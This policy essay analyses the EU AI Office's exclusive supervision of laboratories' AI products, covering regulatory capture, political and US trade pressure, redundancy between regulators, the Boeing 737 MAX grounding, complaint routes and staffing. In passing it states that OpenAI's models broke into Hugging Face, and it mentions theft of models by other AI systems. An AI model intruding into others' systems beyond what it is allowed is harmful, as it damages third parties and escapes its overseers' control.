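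### When disagreement is useful

A second opinion can reveal an error that a single supervisor would not notice. In the American study, the leniency of state supervisors was measurable only because federal examiners rated the same banks. The wider the gap between the two ratings, the more likely the bank was to fail later, so the disagreement was a warning sign.

The warning does little good if nobody has the power to act on it. Agarwal and colleagues cite Washington Mutual, whose 2008 failure was the largest of any bank in US history. A congressional investigation attributed the failure largely to delayed action and inconsistent oversight by two federal agencies, the Office of Thrift Supervision and the FDIC. The economists also argue that a strict supervisor loses some control when it shares the work with a lenient one. When the 1994 law replaced yearly examinations by both supervisors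 with alternating ones, supervision became more lenient overall.

Those results favour always having the stricter and better-equipped supervisor present. That could be the AI Office alone or together with others, so the results do not clearly favour one supervisor over two. The weakness of exclusive competence is that no other authority officially judges the same product under the same law, so no second set of decisions would show if the AI Office were systematically too lenient or too strict with laboratories' chatbots.

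The EU could get some of the benefit of disagreement without conflicting orders. Each year the AI Office could ask two or three national authorities to assess a few of the products it supervises, without telling them its own conclusion. It would still make the only binding decision, but it would have to explain in writing any large difference between its assessment and theirs. The authorities would also learn how to test a frontier product, which most of them will need to do for the rival products they still supervise. More officials would see companies' documents, and the AI Office would need the companies' agreement or a clear legal basis before it shared anything confidential.

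## Is a single supervisor easier to capture?

A second opinion also helps when a supervisor has stopped serving the public. Economists call this regulatory capture, and it could take three forms at the AI Office. Companies could win officials over through lobbying, job offers or constant contact. Political superiors could make the office drop, delay or open cases for reasons unrelated to the law. Officials could also rely so heavily on the laboratories for knowledge that they come to see risks as the laboratories do, even if neither side has bad intentions.

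### Why companies often win

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire their own regulation, and that it works mainly for their benefit. He reasoned that a company often has far more at stake in a rule than any member of the public does. Suppose a rule costs one company a billion euros and gives each person in the EU protection worth about two euros. The company will pay for lawyers, studies and meetings, while hardly anyone else will read the draft. Politicians need money and support to stay in office, and an organised industry can offer both. One of Stigler's examples was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, which tended to be looser where farmers relied heavily on trucks.

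Stigler's theory can't explain why the EU has passed so many digital laws that large companies opposed. It may better explain enforcement, which gets less public attention than new laws. *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), a paper from the Brussels economic think tank Bruegel, cites a study that found American regulators were 44.7% less likely to start enforcement action against banks that lobbied them. Banking is a different industry, but the study measured whether regulators start cases, and critics of the AI Office fear most that the office won't.

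### Are two regulators harder to capture?

Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort gave the best-known argument for dividing regulators in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999). They modelled a regulated firm that can pay officials to keep quiet:

1. The firm knows things that the public doesn't, such as its true costs, and it profits as long as they stay hidden.
2. A regulator sometimes discovers one of these secrets. The firm would pay for silence, up to the profit it would otherwise lose.
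3. Lawmakers can keep the regulator honest by making honesty more rewarding than silence. The more the firm would pay, the more this costs.
4. If the firm has two secrets, the value of silence about one depends on whether the other comes out. A regulator that knows both can ask for exactly what its silence is worth.
5. If two regulators each know one secret, each has to name a price without knowing what the other has found.

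Suppose a firm would pay a regulator up to 80 to keep quiet about one secret if its other secret stays hidden, and up to 20 if it doesn't, and that both cases are equally likely. A regulator that knows which case applies can ask for the full amount each time and collect 50 on average. A regulator that has to guess can ask for 20 and always get it, or ask for 80 and get it half the time, which averages 40. The second regulator stands to gain less from a bribe, so keeping it honest costs less.

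The argument depends on the two regulators not making a joint deal with the firm. It also leaves out the drawback that honest regulators have to coordinate once they are divided. Separation is therefore most valuable where capture is a serious danger.

The AI Office can legally bargain with laboratories, for example by closing a product case in return for commitments under Article 75b. A laboratory might offer better safeguards in its app and hope that the Office will be patient about a late report on its model. The Office can make that trade because it runs both cases, whereas a national authority that ran only the product case could not have. Such a deal might serve the public well, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it did.

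The theory applies less to frontier risks, because the AI Office already supervised models alone before 2026, and a separate supervisor for a general chatbot would have had no product rule to enforce on weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Even then, a laboratory that had captured the AI Office would not have needed to win over another supervisor. The 2026 change gives companies more room to bargain, mainly over manipulation, intimate images and, from December 2027, high-risk products such as recruitment tools.

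### The dispute over independence

The Commission wants European businesses to use more AI, and in spring 2026 most of the AI Office's units worked on research, innovation or applications. Uuk reports that Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, presented his approach to AI uptake at the November 2026 AI Board meeting where Member States also discussed the prohibitions.

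Under the EU's 2026 amendments, the AI Office may also run a regulatory sandbox for products that it alone supervises. These supervised trials are meant partly to speed up access to the EU market. Officials who have helped a company launch a product may be reluctant to order it off the market later.

Member States asked in December 2025 whether the AI Office would be independent enough to supervise products, and whether it would become an agency. In its reply, which appears in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the Commission said that the office has the powers of a market surveillance authority but is not one, so the independence requirements for those authorities don't apply to it. The Commission also saw no need for an agency, since it already enforces competition law and the rules on AI models. It proposed to fund the new posts from the Digital Europe Programme, which mainly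 exists to spread digital technology.

The reply fits the wording of the Act. Article 70 requires national authorities to use their powers independently, impartially and without bias, and the AI Office is not a national authority. But a company facing a large fine, or a victim hoping for one, needs an impartial supervisor whether the AI Office or a national authority handles the case. The final law gives critics a little support, because recital 33 says that the office needs all the "powers and responsibilities" of a market surveillance authority, and impartiality is arguably one of those responsibilities. But a recital can't create a duty by itself, and Article 75a lists only powers, so the Commission's reading would probably survive in court.

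General EU law fills part of the gap. The Charter of Fundamental Rights entitles everyone to impartial treatment by EU institutions, and the treaties forbid commissioners from taking instructions from governments. But these rules don't stop a commissioner from telling the AI Office to delay action until after a trade summit.

A 2025 article on Verfassungsblog, a German constitutional law site, describes the same mismatch in the Digital Services Act, which requires national authorities to have "complete independence" but sets no similar requirement for the Commission.

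Austria objected most strongly, writing in February 2026 that the AI Office could not "by any stretch be construed to be independent from political functions". It was commenting on the draft that the European Parliament and Council later amended and adopted. Its main concern was the supervision of police, migration authorities and courts, whose internal processes and data a supervisor can see. It also proposed a sentence that would have applied Article 70 to the AI Office.

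Legislators partly addressed the concern about police and courts by leaving some of those bodies' systems to national authorities. They did not adopt the sentence on Article 70. Instead they added Article 64(3), which provides for the office to have adequate resources "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure" and so does not guarantee a particular amount.

### Pressure from the United States

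Most of the evidence on political pressure comes from the Commission's enforcement of other digital laws. *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) says that in 2025 the Commission delayed decisions against Apple and Meta under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant platforms, after the US threatened tariffs. It also says that in early 2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, personally directed the delay of a fine that the competition department had already prepared against Google's search business. *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (Bertuzzi, 2026) mentions media reports that the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, had lobbied to delay a sanction against Google to protect a trade truce with the US.

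Bruegel notes that the Commission had already suspended work on a digital levy in 2021 under American pressure. In 2024 the Commission dropped sovereignty requirements from a planned certification scheme for cloud services, after the US threatened to shut European companies out of government contracts.

However, the Commission has not simply given in. It fined the social network X €120 million in December 2025 and, according to Euronews, fined Google €890 million despite looming US tariffs. It has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of their safety incidents.

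Formal proceedings against either company would test the office's independence. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, the EU is renewing its push for a global AI pact, which it hopes will be easier to reach now that the US midterm elections have weakened President Trump. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, is pursuing the issue through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. A case against an American laboratory could hinder these talks or serve as a bargaining chip, and either would be a reason to time the case around the talks rather than the evidence.

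Political pressure can also make enforcement too harsh. Bruegel warns that the Commission might penalise foreign companies unduly in the false belief that this would make the EU less dependent on their technology. It argues that an independent authority would have less reason to favour domestic firms. In AI, such favouritism could mean gentler treatment for a European laboratory such as Mistral.

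Bruegel's paper uses a simple game to show how independence might help against trade threats. The EU gains B when it enforces its rules against an American company, and the US loses L. A trade war costs the EU D and the US d, and D is larger than B.

| | US retaliates | US does not retaliate |
|---|---|---|
| EU enforces | EU: B − D; US: −L − d | EU: B; US: −L |
| EU does not enforce | EU: −D; US: −d | EU: 0; US: 0 |

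Retaliation costs the US d whatever the EU does, so a government that cared only about these payoffs would not retaliate, and the EU would enforce. But if the US convinces the EU that it will retaliate against every enforcement decision, enforcing gives the EU B − D, which is negative, and not enforcing gives it 0, so the EU stops enforcing. If an independent agency has to apply the law regardless, the EU can no longer choose the bottom row, where it doesn't enforce. Threats then gain the US nothing, and Bruegel expects the US to stop carrying them out in the long run. Bruegel gives the example of a British investigation of X, over which the US State Department threatened retaliation in January 2026. The British government could not have stopped the investigation, because an independent regulator, Ofcom, was running it.

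This conclusion depends on the US giving up. If it retaliated anyway, perhaps to warn other countries, the EU would suffer D each time and no politician could end the dispute by dropping the case. The US could also ask for a change in the law, which is realistic because EU legislators adopted the 2026 amendments to the AI Act less than eight months after the Commission proposed them.

Supervision by 27 national authorities would give some protection too, because a foreign government would have to persuade all of them. But that government could still press the Commission to object to a national restriction, and the Commission would decide the dispute under the safeguard procedure.

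### Lobbying over the Code and the Omnibus

The digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose from €97 million in 2021 to €151 million in 2025, according to Zenner and Koomen. The five largest US platforms together met with the Commission more than once a day. These figures cover all digital policy, so they are weak evidence about the AI Office in particular.

The drafting of the Code of Practice is more relevant, because the AI Office organised it. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that track and criticise corporate lobbying, reported that model providers had attended their own workshops with the experts writing the Code. Civil-society groups had much less access. Some special access was reasonable, since the providers would have to sign and apply the Code. But during the drafting, large-scale discrimination was also dropped from the list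 of risks that every signatory must assess, and civil-society groups objected. The companies did not get everything they wanted. Meta refused to sign the final Code in July 2025, which it probably would not have done if it had controlled the text.

Companies also lobbied to delay the Act. Newswav's *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* describes business demands for a two-year pause, which the Commission at first resisted. Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify* reports that 43 associations warned in July 2025 of growing pressure to "stop the clock". Four months later the Commission proposed a delay, and the final law postponed the high-risk duties by a year or more.

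It is hard to tell how much lobbying contributed to the delay. The official reasons, late standards and missing national authorities, were real. The Commission's power to enforce the rules on models, which matter more for frontier risks, began on schedule in August 2026. If companies did shape the outcome, they seem to have had more success with product rules than with model rules.

The European consumer organisation BEUC thinks the changes will mostly benefit companies that already dominate the data industry. But its *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) welcomes the AI Office's wider powers, provided they come with safeguards, transparency and enough resources. So an organisation worried about Big Tech's influence can still prefer a strong central office.

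### Approving a product and policing it later

Article 75(1e) could make the AI Office less impartial even without outside pressure, because it makes the Office responsible for both assessing certain high-risk products before sale and policing them afterwards, if they are products it supervises. Normally, a company hires a notified body, a testing organisation approved by a country, to assess such products, and a separate market surveillance authority polices them.

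Spain warned in its comments on the draft that giving the Commission responsibility for assessments could significantly undermine its independence. If a laboratory's facial-recognition tool passed an assessment carried out on the Commission's behalf and later misidentified people, the AI Office might have to admit that the assessment was wrong to act against the tool. Spain also wanted the Commission to meet the same requirements as other assessors, and worried that it might favour particular notified bodies.

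The final text requires the Commission to entrust the assessments to notified bodies ("shall"), whereas the draft only allowed it to ("may"). This is an improvement because the testers will work outside the Commission, for organisations that national authorities approve and monitor.

The notified body is still an incomplete check because it acts on behalf of the Commission, which can withdraw the task with immediate effect if it judges the work inadequate. Article 75(1e) also sets no criteria for choosing between notified bodies. The company still pays the body directly, but it has to apply to the Commission and so can't shop around for a lenient assessor. The new arrangement may therefore make capture by companies a little harder and political influence a little easier.

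For now this affects few products. According to recital 43, biometric systems are the only high-risk uses in Annex III that can require an outside assessment, and their makers can often avoid it by following official standards. Products such as medical devices mostly remain with national authorities. For biometric systems meant for the police, the Act makes the market surveillance authority the assessor, and Austria took that authority to be the AI Office. The duty to use notified bodies probably prevents the AI Office from taking this role, but this isn't explicit in the final text.

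### Depending on the laboratories for knowledge

The laboratories know more about frontier models than any regulator, and the AI Office relies on their reports for much of its information. The laboratories also influence the standards it applies, because the Act often measures safeguards against the state of the art, which in practice means roughly what the leading laboratories do. If they all used the same weak safeguard, an official who knew only their work might think it adequate.

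The AI Office can get advice from elsewhere, such as the scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts with two-year terms, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). But Zenner and Koomen warn that companies can also gain influence through outside experts with undisclosed ties to them. The Commission has to check model evaluators' contracts from only the previous 12 months, a short period in a field where many specialists have worked for a laboratory or hope to.

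A central office is probably less prone to capture through reliance on companies for information. An authority with one or two AI specialists depends more on a company's explanations than an office with a safety unit of over 40 people does. The AI Office now also handles complaints and product tests, which give it information that the companies did not select.

### Are national regulators safer?

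Defenders of the AI Office can point out that companies and governments capture national regulators too, especially where large firms have their EU headquarters. Many American technology companies have theirs in Ireland, so the Irish data protection authority is their lead supervisor under the GDPR. Zenner and Koomen cite the privacy campaigner Max Schrems, who says that the authority dismisses 99.93% of complaints without a substantive decision and has never completed an inquiry into Google. Ireland has also appointed a former Meta lobbyist as a data protection commissioner.

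The Irish case is a weaker argument for the AI Office than it seems. Irish leniency matters so much because a lead supervisor can delay a case for the whole EU. The AI Act has no lead authority for products under national supervision, so a lenient national authority cannot protect a company in other member states. Still, the AI Office depends less than Ireland on any one company's jobs and taxes. In the American bank study, state supervisors became more lenient when the local economy was weak, which suggests that this independence helps.

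National authorities are not always independent of their governments either, although Article 70 requires them to be. Hungary's main authority is a minister. FoxxeLabs' *Irish Oireachtas Committee Demands Independent AI Office as August Deadline Looms* (2026) reports that an Irish parliamentary committee objected in June 2026 to a plan to make the country's AI office a unit of the enterprise department.

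The AI Office is also easier to watch, because journalists, campaigners, the European Parliament and 27 governments can follow one office more closely than they could follow 27 authorities. Its duty to publish decisions under Article 75d(4) covers commitments as well as breaches. It also seems to cover decisions to close a case without finding a breach, because those come under the same article as fines.

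But the AI Office's duty to publish starts only once it opens a formal case. If it never opens one, it must give its reasons to any national authority that asked it to act, though the amendments don't require it to make those reasons public. A captured office would therefore find it easiest to favour companies before a case began.

### Separating promotion from safety

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power after a 1954 law made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both promoting civilian nuclear energy and ensuring its safety. In 1961 the agency put its safety staff under a separate director, but this did not satisfy its critics. Hearings in 1972 and 1973 revealed that some of the agency's own experts doubted whether emergency cooling systems would work. In 1974 Congress replaced the agency with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which handled safety, and the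 Energy Research and Development Administration, which handled research and promotion.

When Congress separated the promotion of nuclear power from its safety regulation, it did not divide the supervision of reactors by component. The closest equivalent for AI would be an independent office that supervises both models and products, while the Commission promotes AI. The example therefore supports moving the AI Office out of the Commission, as some critics want, but not returning to separate supervisors for models and products.

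Attitudes also took time to change after the split. After the accident at the Three Mile Island power station in 1979, the official inquiry found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission still had some of the old promotional outlook. The research that Bruegel reviews is also mixed. A study of competition authorities in 30 countries found that legally independent ones had a better reputation for quality, but two other studies found that legal independence has no effect if the government keeps control in practice.

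During negotiations over the AI Act, members of the European Parliament proposed a more independent AI Office, just short of a full EU agency and accountable to the Parliament and the Council, as PYMNTS's *MEPs push for new office to enforce the EU's AI rulebook* reports. Conservative members had earlier opposed an agency because of the cost.

Zenner and Koomen now propose to turn an existing EU executive agency for health and digital programmes into a digital enforcement agency during the 2028–2034 budget period. It would supervise the largest platforms and the providers of general-purpose models, and treaty changes would later make it fully independent. They want to move in stages because a 1958 Court of Justice ruling, *Meroni*, limits how much discretion the EU can give agencies. The Court relaxed the limit in 2014 but did not remove it.

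In March 2026, Bruegel recommended an independent agency for the Digital Services Act, but not yet for the AI Act. It argued that AI rules were still changing too quickly, and that the Commission would lose expertise it needs to revise them. Amendments have since given the AI Office wider powers over products. This strengthens the case for an agency, because the office can now fine a company over both its model and its chatbot. But the high-risk rules have not started to apply, so Bruegel's concern about unstable rules is still partly valid. The Act requires the Commission to assess in 2029 whether enforcement has shortcomings that a new agency should resolve.

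Legislators could make two smaller changes sooner. They could adopt Austria's sentence applying Article 70 to the AI Office, and they could require the office to publish its reasons, without business secrets, whenever it declines a national authority's request to act. Both changes would require amending the Act, and only the Commission can formally propose an amendment.

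## What happens if the only supervisor misses a problem or does not act?

A supervisor can fail without being captured. Its staff may not have time to check a product, may trust a company's report too readily, or may find a problem and underestimate how urgent it is. If the AI Office fails in one of these ways when supervising a laboratory's own chatbot, no other authority can step in under the AI Act.

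### The case for overlap and the case against it

In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), the political scientist Martin Landau disputed the common view that giving two agencies the same job wastes money. Engineers build reliable machines from unreliable parts by duplicating the important ones, such as a car's brake circuits. If each of two circuits fails one time in a hundred and the failures are unrelated, both fail together one time in ten thousand. Landau thought governments could become more reliable in the same way, and he cited the American constitution, with its separate branches and its states alongside a federal government. On his view, a reform that removes every duplicate also removes the backup that would catch a mistake.

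The comparison with brakes works only if supervisors fail independently and each does its job whether or not there is another. A second brake circuit doesn't make the first less reliable, but officials might be less careful if they know another supervisor is also checking.

Michael Ting, also a political scientist, modelled this problem in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003). In his model, agencies decide how much effort to make. Each would rather make less effort and benefits if any of them succeeds, so each has a reason to leave the work to the others. Several agencies can then achieve less than one would alone. Ting found that overlap is most useful when no agency shares the goals of the politicians who created it, and less useful when even one agency largely shares them.

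Whether the AI Office should be the only supervisor therefore depends partly on its motives. A second supervisor adds little and might make everyone less diligent if the office wants roughly what the legislators wanted, but it could add a lot if the office is timid or under political pressure to go slowly.

### An illustration with numbers

Suppose a laboratory's product has a serious fault. The probabilities here are made up and only illustrate how the comparison works.

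Three national authorities with less expertise could together be slightly more likely to find a fault than one expert office. For example, if the office finds it with probability 0.6 and each authority, working independently, finds it with probability 0.3, the chance that all three authorities miss it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34. The chance that at least one of them finds it is then about 0.66.

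Suppose the three authorities rely on the same company report in half of all cases. In those cases they succeed or fail together, so their chance of success is 0.3, the same as for one authority. Their overall chance is the average of 0.66 and 0.3, which is 0.48, clearly lower than the expert office's. With these numbers, the three authorities do better than the office only if they rely on the same report in fewer than about one case in six.

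For frontier risks, the real share is probably much higher. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* that compliance and frontier safety still depend partly on the providers' own criteria. Providers decide what "safe" means, which test results are conclusive and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose these choices as decisions. Three authorities that read the same report would probably all miss the same problem. Authorities are more independent when the public can see the harm, because each one hears from victims in its own country.

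Free-riding can also make a fault less likely to be found. If each authority expects the others to look, and its own chance of finding the fault falls from 0.3 to 0.2, even three fully independent authorities have a 0.49 probability of finding it between them.

However, legislators could have let national authorities act alongside the AI Office, which changes the result considerably.

| Who looks for the fault | Assumption | Chance that someone finds it |
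|---|---|---|
| Expert office alone | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Three authorities | 0.3 each, independent | 0.66 |
| Three authorities | 0.3 each, same report in half of cases | 0.48 |
| Three authorities | 0.2 each because of free-riding, independent | 0.49 |
| Office and three authorities | 0.6 and 0.3 each, independent | 0.86 |
| Office and three authorities | As above, but in half of cases the authorities know only what the office knows | 0.73 |

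In the last row, overlap would be worse than the office alone only if the office became so much less diligent that its own chance fell from 0.6 to about 0.4. That seems unlikely for an office whose staff do this work full time. Ting's argument probably gives more reason to doubt the diligence of the national authorities, which might reasonably assume that the office is handling the problem.

Overlap also produces more false alarms. If each of the four supervisors independently had a 5% chance of wrongly restricting a safe product, the chance that at least one did so would be 19%. That might be too high for a recruitment tool. But it would make sense to accept more false alarms when a fault could help someone build a weapon, because missing it would be far worse than taking a safe chatbot off the market for a few weeks.

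Somebody has to act on a fault once it is found. If the office finds 60% of faults and acts on 80% of those, it deals with 48% of all faults on its own. If the three authorities also look independently and send the office what they find, the figure rises to 69%. If each authority could act on its own findings as readily as the office does, it would be 77%.

Giving national officials only a right to alert the office could therefore provide most of the benefit of overlapping supervision, as long as they keep examining products they can't restrict and the office takes their findings as seriously as its own.

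### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed soon after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Less than five months earlier, a Lion Air plane of the same type had crashed off Indonesia, killing 189. China's aviation regulator grounded the aircraft on 11 March. Singapore, Australia, the United Kingdom and the EU's aviation agency, among others, followed on 12 March.

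The FAA, the American regulator that had certified the aircraft, said on 12 March that its review had found no systemic performance issues and no basis for grounding it. Canada barred the plane the next day. A few hours later the FAA grounded it, citing new satellite data and evidence from the crash site.

The other regulators could act because each had power over its own airspace. If they had only been able to send the FAA a reasoned request, it would have refused on 12 March. But overlapping powers brought the decision to ground the plane forward by only about two days, and no 737 MAX crashed in that time. The FAA could also argue that it was right to wait for evidence, since some of the others grounded the plane as a precaution before they knew what had caused the crash.

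Overlapping supervision had already failed before the crashes, at a more important stage. The same foreign regulators had let the 737 MAX into service, relying largely on the approval of the FAA, which had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. All of them underestimated the danger of flight-control software that could push the plane's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The many supervisors got most of their knowledge from Boeing. After the crashes, the EU agency did its own review and let the plane fly again in January 2021, two months after the FAA and with some conditions of its own.

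Extra regulators helped only after the danger was visible to everyone, not while the evidence was in the manufacturer's files. For AI, this suggests national authorities would be a useful backstop against harms that people notice, such as non-consensual intimate images. They would be much less useful against a model's hidden ability to help with a biological weapon, unless they ran their own tests.

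### What others can do if the AI Office is slow

Five routes remain, but none of them lets anyone else restrict the product under the AI Act.

| Route | Who can use it | What it covers | What the user can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request under Article 75(2a) | National market surveillance authorities | Products that the AI Office supervises | An answer within four months |
| Complaint under Article 85 | Anyone | The same products | No right to a decision |
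| Whistleblower tool | People who work with AI providers | Products and models | Confidential treatment |
| Alert from the scientific panel | The panel's experts | Models | No right to an investigation |
| Action for failure to act | Mainly governments and EU institutions | Failure to fulfil a legal duty | A court ruling, after a year or more |

Under Article 75(2a), in the text that the European Commission publishes, a national authority must have "well-founded and sufficient reasons" to suspect a breach before it sends a request to the AI Office. The office can open a case itself if it has "reasonable grounds". The test therefore sounds stricter for the authority, which can't investigate the provider under the Act, than for the office, which can. The request must name the company, describe the facts and identify the rules it may have broken. It must also go through the country's single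 point of contact, so a country that hasn't named one has no obvious way to send a request.

The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request. Within four months it must announce that it will use its powers or explain why it won't. If it goes ahead, it must keep the contact point informed of major developments but has no deadline for finishing the case. If it refuses, the authority can't act in its place, and the European AI Board can't overrule the refusal. The amendments also require the AI Office to notify a national authority before restricting a product in that authority's country, but they don't give the authority a right to demand a restriction.

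If an authority had sent a request on 2 August 2026, the first day the new powers applied, the answer would have been due four months later, on 2 December. By comparison, most of the world grounded the 737 MAX in three days.

According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), people and companies can use the AI Office's complaint tool to report providers of the systems that the office supervises. The channel for reporting model providers is for firms that build systems on their models. This leaves a gap for frontier risks, because the duties concerning weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control fall on model providers. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face could have used that channel only if it built systems on OpenAI's models. Otherwise, it could have written to the office, as anyone can, but the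 office would not have had to treat the letter as a complaint.

Article 85 of the AI Act also gives complainants fewer rights than the GDPR does. Authorities must take complaints into account in their supervision, but they don't have to give the complainant a decision. Under the GDPR, a person can take a data protection authority to court if it leaves a complaint unanswered for three months.

The gap matters more if the office relies on complaints to find problems. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech article for businesses, predicts that enforcement will be selective and driven by complaints for the next few years. It tells companies that their main risk for now is a complaint rather than a random audit.

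**Whistleblowing** may be the most valuable of the five routes for frontier risks, because a laboratory's staff may know about a danger that no customer or victim could notice. But reports made through the whistleblower tool go to the same office, and they are of little use if it is too busy to follow them up. Under the EU's whistleblower directive, however, people who report a breach to an authority and see no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases, can generally go public and keep their legal protection. This is a real option for an employee in Paris, but probably not for one in California.

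The scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. Its experts are better placed than a national authority to recognise a dangerous capability, and they do not work for the Commission. But the Commission decides whether to use its powers after an alert. Under the 2024 text of Article 91, as reproduced by Better Regulation, it also decides whether to send a company the panel's questions. The panel first met only in the summer of 2026, so it is too early to judge how the Commission responds to its alerts.

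If the AI Office refused to act on an alert, there would at least be a record of the alert. The Office has to tell the AI Board about alerts before it acts on them, so representatives of 27 governments could ask why nothing had happened. A leak might also embarrass the Commission more than an unanswered complaint would.

Under Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a Member State or an EU institution such as the Parliament can sue the Commission, which includes the AI Office, in the EU courts for failing to act. The applicant must first formally call on the Commission to act. If the Commission doesn't take a position within two months, the applicant has another two months to sue. Private individuals can sue only if the Commission failed to adopt a decision that it should have addressed to them, and the AI Act gives ordinary complainants no right to such a decision.

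This action would work best if the AI Office missed the four-month deadline, because that duty is clear. But a government could not sue until at least six months after its original request, and a judgment would normally take more than a year after that. A reasoned refusal usually ends the action. The government would then have to ask the court to annul the refusal, and the Commission generally has wide discretion over which cases to pursue. Even if the first action succeeded, the court would only declare that the Commission should have acted, and the Commission would then have to comply.

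Anyone in the EU can also complain to the European Ombudsman about maladministration, but the Ombudsman's findings don't bind the Commission.

EU privacy law offers a better backstop, because an authority that isn't leading a case can still impose an urgent measure on its own territory for up to three months. A similar rule in the AI Act would let a national authority take a harmful app off its own market while the AI Office investigated and made the final decision. Companies would probably object that 27 authorities could each call their case urgent, so legislators would have to define urgency narrowly.

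### Staff

How likely the AI Office is to miss a problem depends heavily on how many people it has. Stan put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people in July 2026, slightly below the Commission's figure. Agence Europe reported that most of them have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity expertise helps with one of the Code's four main risks, but it is less clear how many of them could judge a test on biological weapons.

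ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives the EU some cybersecurity expertise outside the AI Office. It supports the Commission department that contains the AI Office, and Anthropic has offered ENISA access to its Mythos model. However, ENISA cannot enforce the AI Act.

The Commission expected 53 product supervision posts in Brussels to replace an estimated 117 across the Member States, about four per country. On Landau's view, some of the 64 posts saved would have been a reserve, because the officials in them might have noticed what Brussels had missed. But it's doubtful that four officials in one country could test a frontier product well, and some countries would have found it hard to hire even four.

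Critics think the AI Office is far too small. According to AI Founders, eight safety think tanks and dozens of experts urged the Commission in an open letter to raise staff numbers to 160 by 2030. Axel Voss, a conservative German member of the European Parliament, had already asked for at least 200 people in the compliance and safety units alone, according to Transformer's 2025 news article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

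Transformer also compared the AI Office with the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models but doesn't enforce any law. The institute started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million, and at least two of the office's staff moved there in 2025. A supervisor competing with AI laboratories and a better-funded institute for the same few specialists may not be able to fill its posts, even if it has the budget to hire.

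### The first four months of enforcement

In the year before its enforcement powers began, the AI Office, the only supervisor for AI models, could only support companies, receive information and hold technical discussions with them (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). No national authority could enforce the model rules during that year either. The delay was deliberate, but a company that ignored its duties faced no enforcement that year, just as if the supervisor had failed to act.

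The office used its new powers quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. They went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

A smaller group received the security questions. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), a consultancy's summary of a press report, states that the questions covered protection against theft of a model by people or other AI systems, and what developers had done about outside evaluators' safety recommendations. The Commission did not name the recipients. Virkkunen said the Commission had not asked every provider because it had been in close dialogue with some of them in recent months.

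That is a sensible way to use a small staff, but it works only if informal contact has revealed enough. The office may place the most trust in a company it talks to often, and if that trust is misplaced, nobody else has the power to send the formal questions.

Critics have complained mainly about pace. Voss, an ally of the Commission's president, said in the autumn that the Commission's working methods don't suit such fast-moving technology and that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted, according to Uuk's newsletter. Uuk also summarises a New York Times investigation that called the Act a cautionary tale, slowed by worries about competitiveness and by shortages of staff and money.

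The Advisory Forum, which brings together companies and civil society to advise the office, was also set up late. Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* complained about how long this was taking after applications closed in September 2025. The forum held its second meeting on 16 November 2026, according to Uuk.

The Commission replies that its powers are sufficient. The EU says the Act forces companies to assess and reduce risks under threat of massive fines or even bans, according to Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026). Virkkunen also promised to keep enforcing the rules despite American resistance and called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations. These replies defend the law and the Commission's resolve, but Voss and the New York Times mostly doubt that the office has the staff and working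 methods to use its powers in time.

The best guide to how long a case might take is the Digital Services Act, which the Commission also enforces. The Commission opened its first formal case under that law, against X, in December 2023, about four months after the largest platforms' duties began, and fined X two years later, in December 2025. If it opens a case against OpenAI or Anthropic this winter, it will have started about as quickly, and at the same pace it would reach a decision around the end of 2028. In an urgent case the Commission can order interim measures much sooner, but it would have to decide to do so itself.

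## What can national authorities see that a central office may miss?

Even a well-staffed, fast AI Office could miss a problem that appears in only one country. Defenders of national supervision argue that local authorities would notice it because they are closer to the people who use the product. That is plausible for a recruitment tool, but much less clear for an AI model that helps users with weapons, because such help is equally dangerous everywhere.

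### What local scrutiny consists of

People who think an AI product has harmed them usually turn first to someone nearby, such as the police, a consumer group or a data protection authority. BEUC argues that national authorities are often consumers' first contact and so play a key role in spotting harmful practices. People are more likely to be unaware of the AI Office than unable to write to it, since EU citizens can write to the EU institutions in any of the 24 official languages and get an answer in the same one.

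Knowledge of local institutions is harder to replace. If the AI Office tested a laboratory's recruitment tool with CVs that were identical except for the names, the test would work only if the names carried the right associations. An official in Bratislava probably knows which surnames Slovak employers link with the Roma minority, but a tester in Brussels may not. *Schützen* (2026), a safety test in Bulgarian and German, dealt with the same problem by giving the people in its adapted English questions local names. Claire and Keisha, for example, became Pepa and Senya for Bulgarian readers and Gertrude and Karina for German ones. The adaptation relied on native Bulgarian speakers who had also studied in Germany.

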